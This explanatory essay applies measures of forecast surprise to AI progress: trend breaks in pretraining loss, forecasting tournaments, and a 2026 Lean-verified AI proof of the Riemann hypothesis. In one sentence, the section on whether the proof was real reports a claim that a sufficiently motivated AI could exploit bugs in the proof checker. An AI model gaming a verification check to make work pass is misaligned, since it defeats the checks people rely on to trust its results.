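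A forecaster who finds a conflict between her prior and the data may want to change the prior, but doing so after seeing the data looks like cheating. Nott and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that whether the change is justified depends on why the conflict arose. Suppose the prior came from an earlier experiment, and the conflict leads someone to discover that the earlier data were misreported. Correcting the prior is then reasonable, even though nobody would have looked for the error without the conflict. Nott and colleagues admit that other cases are less clear.

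Nott and colleagues place the prior in a larger family and calculate how quickly the log probability of the outcome would rise as the prior changed in a chosen direction. For a normal forecast, moving the centre by a small fraction of a standard deviation raises it at a rate of z, and widening the forecast by a small percentage raises it at a rate of z² − 1. A forecaster can add up the first quantity over many results to look for bias, and the second to look for overconfidence. If the family contains a prior that fits better, she can't simply adopt it, because Nott and colleagues say that any new prior would also need checking for conflict with the data.

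If a forecaster invents a hypothesis to explain one result, she can't also count that result as one of its successful predictions. She should give the hypothesis the prior it would have deserved before the result, then see whether it predicts the results of later releases better than her old list of hypotheses does.

### Outlier or change of trend

When an AI result falls far from an extrapolated trend, the result may be a fluke or a faulty measurement, in which case the old trend still holds. Or the trend may have changed, so that older results are no longer a good guide.

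The *Bayes factor surprise*, a change-point measure from Modirshanechi and colleagues, suits this choice. Suppose a trend predicts the next result with a standard deviation of 1, while a forecaster starting over would use a standard deviation of 5. A result 3 units above the trend's prediction is 15 times as probable under the new forecast, so its Bayes factor surprise is 15.

This number alone can't distinguish a changed trend from a faulty measurement. In the following example, the forecaster starts with a 5% chance that the result is faulty and a 2% chance that it reflects a lasting change of level. Both make a result of 3 equally probable. The last two rows assume that only one such fault or change can occur:

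| | Trend holds, result is a fluke | Faulty result | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| After a result of 3 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| After a second result of 3 | 4% | 4% | 92% |
| After a second result of 0 | 54% | 44% | 2% |

After the first result, a fault is still 2.5 times as probable as a change. The second result makes it almost certain which of the two occurred. So after one extreme result, it can be right to update only slightly and plan to examine the next one closely.

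OpenAI's data on pretraining loss are a real example. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published a record of how well the company's models predict text before any further training. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average surprisal of the next piece of text under the model's forecast. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

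Later models show whether a surprising result was an outlier, a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. After an outlier they return to the old trend line, after a jump they stay a fixed distance below it, and with a faster trend they fall further and further below it. OpenAI's series seems to contain an outlier from 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the unusually large GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4. The 2026 improvement has continued over several models, so one bad measurement can't explain it.

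It is harder to say whether the faster pace will last. The series has only 13 models, and the size of the change depends on how METR fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could have made the earlier trend look too flat but couldn't have caused a break in 2026.

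gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the new models then benefited from two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the loss should fall quickly until OpenAI has caught up and then slow down. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right but considers it the hypothesis to beat. Until the catching up ends, it predicts much the same data as a lasting acceleration, so even a very clear break does little to decide between them.

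METR found no matching break in two indices that combine many capability tests, Epoch AI's and its own, which is another reason for caution. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can improve test scores without much change in loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which METR thinks shows a less distinct acceleration.

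A trend for the whole industry can also mislead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Someone who looked only at the best model from any company might conclude that progress had accelerated twice and was now four times as fast.

Testing each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it helps guard against seeing trend breaks where there are none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability this way and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster who had dismissed each strong reasoning model as an outlier would have missed the acceleration.

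### The record since 2021

The case for a missing hypothesis is stronger if forecasters keep making the same mistake. An early example is a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, organised in 2021. The forecasters expected a top score of 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, but the actual score was 50.3%. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt reported that two of the contest's four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

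Steinhardt concluded that the forecasts were not very good, though better than Steinhardt's own, and that AI capabilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured robustness to deliberately misleading images. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022, so the MATH result was public for most of it. Superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report from September 2025, examines the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Its summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get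 right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. Converted to bits, they are:

| Result | Superforecasters | Bits | Experts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
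| Total | | 15.0 | | 9.0 |

The probability for each benchmark presumably covers every score at least as high as the one achieved, so these figures are S values. Well-calibrated forecasters would average 1.44 bits per question, or 5.8 bits over four questions. If the questions were independent, such forecasters would have a 0.8% chance of a total at least as high as the superforecasters' 15.0 bits. They would have a 13% chance of reaching the experts' 9.0 bits or more, so the experts' total is unremarkable.

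But the questions weren't independent, because better language models tend to score higher on all three benchmarks. As with OpenAI's risk levels, the joint probability could be as high as the probability of the least likely result alone. The superforecasters' total would then be 5.4 bits instead of 15.0, and the experts' 3.5 instead of 9.0. The true totals lie somewhere between these figures, but nobody recorded the correlations needed to calculate them.

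Correlation matters so much here because the evidence for a biased forecast comes from adding up modest misses, as with the 20 benchmark scores that were all slightly high. Suppose ten independent results are each one standard deviation higher than a forecaster predicted. Together they provide 7.2 bits of evidence that her forecasts are one standard deviation too low. If one result had instead been three standard deviations too high and the other nine exactly as forecast, there would be 2.9 bits of evidence against such a bias. A fault or a lucky set of problems could easily explain a single large miss, but ten independent misses in the same direction would each need a separate explanation. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, one explanation can account for most of them, and the ten modest misses provide only 0.9 bits, little more than one independent miss would.

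Later surveys add misses from different years, which are less likely to share a cause. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 survey about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This apparent miss of several years comes from a test with only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a comment on the post. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one.

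Forecasters underestimated progress in some technologies and overestimated it in others. In the survey of AI forecasts for 2025, only two of the five benchmarks came in well above their medians. The 2022 tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. These errors count against a general rule that technology advances faster than forecasters expect. Taken together, the results support wider forecast ranges for new technologies, and higher central forecasts for AI benchmarks in particular.

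The experts did better on the four AI results, but across all the tournament's resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give forecasters a good reason to change how they predict benchmarks, but don't help much in deciding whose view of 2100 to adopt.

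### How far beliefs moved

People's broader views of AI also changed as these results came in. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, estimated AI's effect on society by 2040 using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

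These updates are small. The experts' published probabilities imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 levels. If we use that figure for both groups and assume bell curves that moved without changing width, the KL divergence is about 0.02 bits for experts and 0.08 bits for superforecasters. It would be somewhat larger for a typical individual, because the published probabilities are averages across people who disagree.

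The gap between 0.08 bits and the superforecasters' 15 bits of surprisal doesn't show that they are ignoring the evidence. The surprisal comes from forecasts made in 2022, and many panelists had presumably absorbed the early results before LEAP first asked them in 2025. How much they should have updated over the following nine months depends on how far events differed from what they expected in 2025. Someone who had already expected rapid progress had no reason to raise her estimate when it arrived.

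The likelihood ratios are also missing. A benchmark result may have astonished a panelist who believes that AI's effect by 2040 depends mostly on regulation or on how quickly companies adopt it. She would consider that result almost as probable if AI reaches level 7 as if it reaches level 9. She could be wrong about that, but the size of her revision doesn't show that she is.

Some individual estimates also changed more than the means did, in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%.

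A series of revisions would be better evidence of under-reaction than the size of any single revision. By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster can't expect her estimate to rise on average, so her past revisions shouldn't help anyone predict the direction of the next. If the same panelists raised their estimates in survey after survey, they would probably be reacting too slowly. Two surveys provide only one revision per person, and all the panelists saw the same nine months of news, so a rise in most of their estimates could just mean that the news was better than expected.

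## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026, measured in each way

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number x is prime by chance, with probability 1/ln x. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n is about as close to the number expected under this assumption as random variation would allow. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000.

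### Was the result real?

A forecaster should first consider whether such an improbable announcement is a mistake, as she would with an extreme benchmark score. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. But the checker is also a program, and Aaronson pointed out on the day of the announcement that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He said a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses, but he still bet that the proof would stand. Several AI results had needed retractions by then, but none of those had a Lean certificate.

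The next day, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code doesn't assume what it should prove.

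*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that several checkers are used in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Suppose someone had given a genuine proof a 0.16% chance of appearing that week, and a false but equally impressive proof a 0.1% chance. The announcement would make her 61.5% sure that the proof was genuine. If a checker has a 1% chance of accepting a false proof, one acceptance raises this to 99.4%, and a second, independent one raises it to 99.99%. If both checkers have the same flaw, the second adds nothing. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, reduces this risk because it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

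The checks therefore rule out a common reason for ignoring an extreme benchmark score. The theorem is proved, so any reason for a small update must come from the likelihoods.

### What forecasters had expected

Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Metaculus's central estimate for the date of a proof was in 2035 only days before the announcement. In July it had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their entries up to date. He assumes that their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. A single date has no surprisal, because it doesn't come with a probability.

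People who followed the news had mixed evidence about how close a proof was. In August, Scientific American reported that a team at Anthropic had told Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude soon gave up and worked on a related question instead. But in September OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids, and in October AI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure.

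Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel also expected more progress than Metaculus's median implies. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that they gave a 10% chance that at least one of the five remaining Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year, a surprisal of 3.3 bits. If they considered all five equally likely to be solved, they gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 2% chance, or 5.6 bits.

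Claude did worse. When asked for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A proof has a surprisal of 11 bits under that forecast. If the probability stayed at 0.05% for every 40-day window, the cumulative chance of a proof would take about 150 years to reach 50%.

Claude later reviewed the forecast and said its biggest error was not treating the question as evidence. Someone who asks whether a proof will appear in the next few weeks may have just heard that one exists. If such a question was 50 times as likely after an announcement as before, Claude should have raised its probability from 0.05% to 2.4%, which would have reduced the surprisal to 5.4 bits. Mowshowitz thinks Claude made several other mistakes and that its confidence was entirely unearned.

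### One proof, several surprisals

The surprisal of a date forecast depends heavily on the period in question. Metaculus's median was about 8.5 years away. Assume that the chance of a proof was the same every year, given that nobody had found one yet. The probability of a proof within t years is then:

p = 1 − e^(−t ln 2 / 8.5)

Alpöge's proof makes the answer "yes" to all three questions in the table. The last two columns show what happens to the surprisal if the assumptions change:

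| Will there be a proof... | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | If the median was only 4.25 years away | If the yearly chance rose steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this week? | 0.16% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 18.1 |
| by the end of 2026? | 0.91% | 6.8 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| before 2028? | 8.7% | 3.5 | 2.6 | 6.4 |

Stale entries affect the surprisals less than the choice of question does. Even if the forecasters' real median was half as far away, each surprisal would fall by only about one bit. The shape of the forecast matters much more. The last column uses a forecast with the same median of 8.5 years, but with almost no chance of a proof in the first few weeks.

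Forecasts give some evidence that the yearly chance is roughly constant. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a Metaculus question about when an AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 75% chance by August 2045. With the same median, a constant yearly chance would reach 75% in June 2045. It would put 23% of the probability before 2030 and 4% after 2070, compared with the forecasters' 26.5% and 7.3%. But Metaculus groups all dates before 2030 together, so its figures don't show how likely the forecasters thought a result in 2026 was.

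Narrowing a question can raise the surprisal a lot while adding little evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to fast and slow AI progress, and expects a proof at a yearly rate of 0.5 if progress is fast and 0.05 if it is slow. A proof in a specific week has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of fast progress, and a proof at any time before 2028 has a ratio of 7.9. Asking about the week instead of the whole period adds 5.5 bits of surprisal but only 0.3 bits of evidence, because most of the extra surprisal comes from the exact week, which was hard to predict under either hypothesis.

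The time left before the deadline also affects the surprisal. In November 2025, Metaculus had a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, from 21 forecasters. At a constant yearly chance, that gives 2.2% for a proof by the end of 2026, or 5.5 bits. By November 2026 the median had moved 24 years earlier, but it gives 6.8 bits for the same deadline because only six weeks were left. Comparing the two surprisals would therefore make the older forecast look better, despite its much later median.

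### Why a z-score works badly here

With a constant yearly chance, the waiting time has a mean and a standard deviation of 12.3 years each. Even a proof the next morning would be only one standard deviation early, so no outcome can have a z-score below −1, however improbable it is. A wait of more than 79 years is as improbable as a proof in the first week, but it has a z-score of at least 5.5.

Using the logarithm of the waiting time overcorrects. A wait of one week then has a z-score of −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 450,000 on a normal curve, but the forecast probability was 1 in 640. Converting the percentile directly gives −3.0, the only one of the three z-scores that matches the forecast probability.

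Even that figure depends on the date from which the wait is measured. The proof came 45 days after OpenAI's October release of hundreds of mathematical results. For a forecaster who held the same 8.5-year median at that release, a proof within 45 days was at the first percentile, a z-score of −2.3. The percentile method corrects for the skew but doesn't determine which waiting time to measure.

### What counts as solving a Millennium problem

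Between August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The experts' median probability was about 10% by 2027, 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter 10% or less.

Part of the disagreement was about mathematics. Forecasters with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company might be a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Those with low estimates said the problems needed deep new concepts, which they didn't expect from current kinds of AI. The first group was right on this point, though OpenAI was the first to solve one.

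The rest was due to the wording of "solved", which meant that the Clay Institute had recognised the solution. The Institute does this only after the solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he could put 2027 at 2% because, under this rule, a solution would have to have appeared by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above most of the panel, so his 2% is almost no evidence of how capable he expected AI to be.

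Alpöge's proof cannot meet the 2027 deadline. When the question for that year resolves "no", Mayland will have a log loss of 0.03 bits and the median expert 0.15, after a year in which AI solved two Millennium problems. The 2030 question could still resolve "yes" or "no". The only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay would put the Riemann prize in late 2033 or later.

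Other forecasts varied with their wording too:

| Question | Probability | Date of forecast | Does Alpöge's proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 58% | January 2025 | Yes, as worded, but Navier-Stokes came first |
| A Millennium Prize awarded before 2028 | 13% | June 2026 | No, because of the two-year rule |
| AI solves one independently, published in a peer-reviewed journal before 2030 | 26.5% | June 2026 | Doubtful, since Alpöge guided Claude |
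| A peer-reviewed Riemann proof by 2028, from people and AI together | 20% | February 2026 | Only if a journal accepts it in time |

The first figure comes from 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* The second is the price in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, which looks much too high given the Clay Institute's rules. The last comes from a tiny play-money market, Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, where a proof by AI alone stood at 3%. If that market pays out, the surprisal will be 5.1 bits if the judges credit AI alone, or 2.3 bits if they give Alpöge part of the credit.

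Alpöge's account suggests that he does. He says he steered the work towards the right setting, using an idea from a simpler problem, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

### The price of P versus NP

The Riemann proof also moved forecasts on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who reported that the chance of a resolution before 2028 had risen on real-money markets from 5% to over 50% in a week.

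Taking the new price as exactly 50%, the odds went from 1 to 19 to even, so the traders behaved as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, or 4.2 bits. The Bayesian surprise is:

0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.05) + 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.95) = 1.66 − 0.46 = 1.2 bits

This is about 15 times the update that Christiano expected to make on transformative AI after an Olympiad gold. Since the probability rose tenfold, the news must have had at most a 10% chance beforehand, and the chance of a Riemann proof that week was well below that.

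If the proof was the traders' only news and they shared Metaculus's 0.16% for that week, they would have had to believe that the proof had a 1.6% chance if P versus NP was going to be resolved before 2028, and a 0.08% chance if it wasn't. Of the 9.3 bits of surprisal, 1.2 would be the update and 8.1 the remainder. The remainder would be large because a proof that week was unlikely in either case.

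Williams reports that on the same day as the proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier-Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Aaronson wrote that P versus NP was now the "Final Boss" of mathematics, but asked how much longer it would remain so. A trader who thought P versus NP still lacked any promising line of attack could reasonably have left the price near 5%. On that view, a Riemann proof is about equally likely whether or not P versus NP is solved before 2028, so the proof's likelihood ratio is close to one.

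Mowshowitz calls the price change an overreaction but says the starting price was too low, which makes the measured update hard to interpret. If the price should have been 15%, the evidence needed to reach 50% has a likelihood ratio of 5.7 instead of 19, and the update is 0.5 bits instead of 1.2. The rest of the movement would be traders correcting an old mistake. The 5% starting price wasn't unusual, though. Metaculus's median date for P versus NP in November 2025 was September 2072, which implies about a 3% chance before 2028 if the yearly chance is constant.

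The prices for different dates are also hard to reconcile. The market price implied a 16% chance of a verified resolution within 37 days, which Mowshowitz considers too high. If the chance before 2028 was 50%, the daily chance over those five weeks was more than three times the average daily chance in 2027. This would make sense if traders suspected that somebody already had a proof. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why the daily chance would fall so sharply at New Year while AI keeps improving. Mowshowitz has no strong view on the 2028 price but thinks the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

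Financial markets seem to have reacted much less. Mowshowitz titles his discussion of them "The Market Does Not Care". A commenter on Aaronson's blog mentions a 12 to 14% fall in Anthropic's value that day, but gives no source and no reason to connect it with the proof. Bitcoin holders worried that the new mathematics might break the cryptography Bitcoin relies on. EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) reports that K33, a digital-asset firm, saw no demonstration of this.

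Share prices can react only slightly to the proof even if the P versus NP market reacts strongly. Share prices depend on future profits, and an investor might think a Riemann proof is about equally likely whether or not AI companies end up very profitable.

### What else the proof predicts

Machine checking can't show what the proof implies about AI's other abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works.

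Yudkowsky also argues that this result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones. When AI solves a few famous problems out of many, those may just be the ones that suited it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, Andrew Sutherland, who later helped to check the proof, said that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. Choosing the test beforehand removes the problem of picking the most striking of many results, but the likelihood ratio still depends on what else could have led to a proof in 2026.

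The problem may have been easier than anyone thought, just as a good Olympiad result may reflect a lucky set of questions. Häggström considers this explanation mostly a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. He quotes Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, who agrees that the problem may have been easier than expected but adds that finding far more efficient AI algorithms may be easier than expected too.

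A second draft proof gives the objection some support. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote more than 900 pages without AI, and another mathematician announced the work hours after Alpöge's proof. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it is correct, a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 without AI, so Alpöge's proof would be weaker evidence of superhuman ability. It would still be evidence of speed, since by Alpöge's timeline only six weeks passed between the OpenAI result that began the work and the finished proof.

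Williams raises a different doubt, that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The following illustration compares this view with Yudkowsky's. The priors and likelihoods are invented, but they give a proof by the end of 2026 a total probability of 0.9%, close to the figure from Metaculus's median:

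| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a proof by the end of 2026 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon excel at anything testable | 20% | 2% | 44% |
| AI will soon excel at mathematics and coding only | 30% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 0.1% | 6% |

The proof has a surprisal of 6.8 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.7 bits. Nearly all of the Bayesian surprise comes from a sharp fall in the probability of the third hypothesis, "neither", which made a proof far less likely than the other two did. The proof favors Yudkowsky's view over Williams's alternative by a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. Someone who had watched AI solve the Navier-Stokes problem in September might have given "neither" a prior of only 10% and divided the rest between the other two in the same proportions. For that person, the surprisal would be 6.0 bits and the Bayesian surprise 0.13 bits.

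Häggström would dispute the likelihoods. He argues that skill at AI research has much in common with mathematical ability, and also with software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI has advanced quickly too. If so, a world in which AI excels at mathematics but can't improve AI should have had a low prior. The proof itself adds little to this argument, which rests on what the abilities have in common. Rapid gains in AI research would distinguish the two views much better than a proof of another famous theorem, since Yudkowsky expects such gains and the narrower hypothesis makes them less likely.
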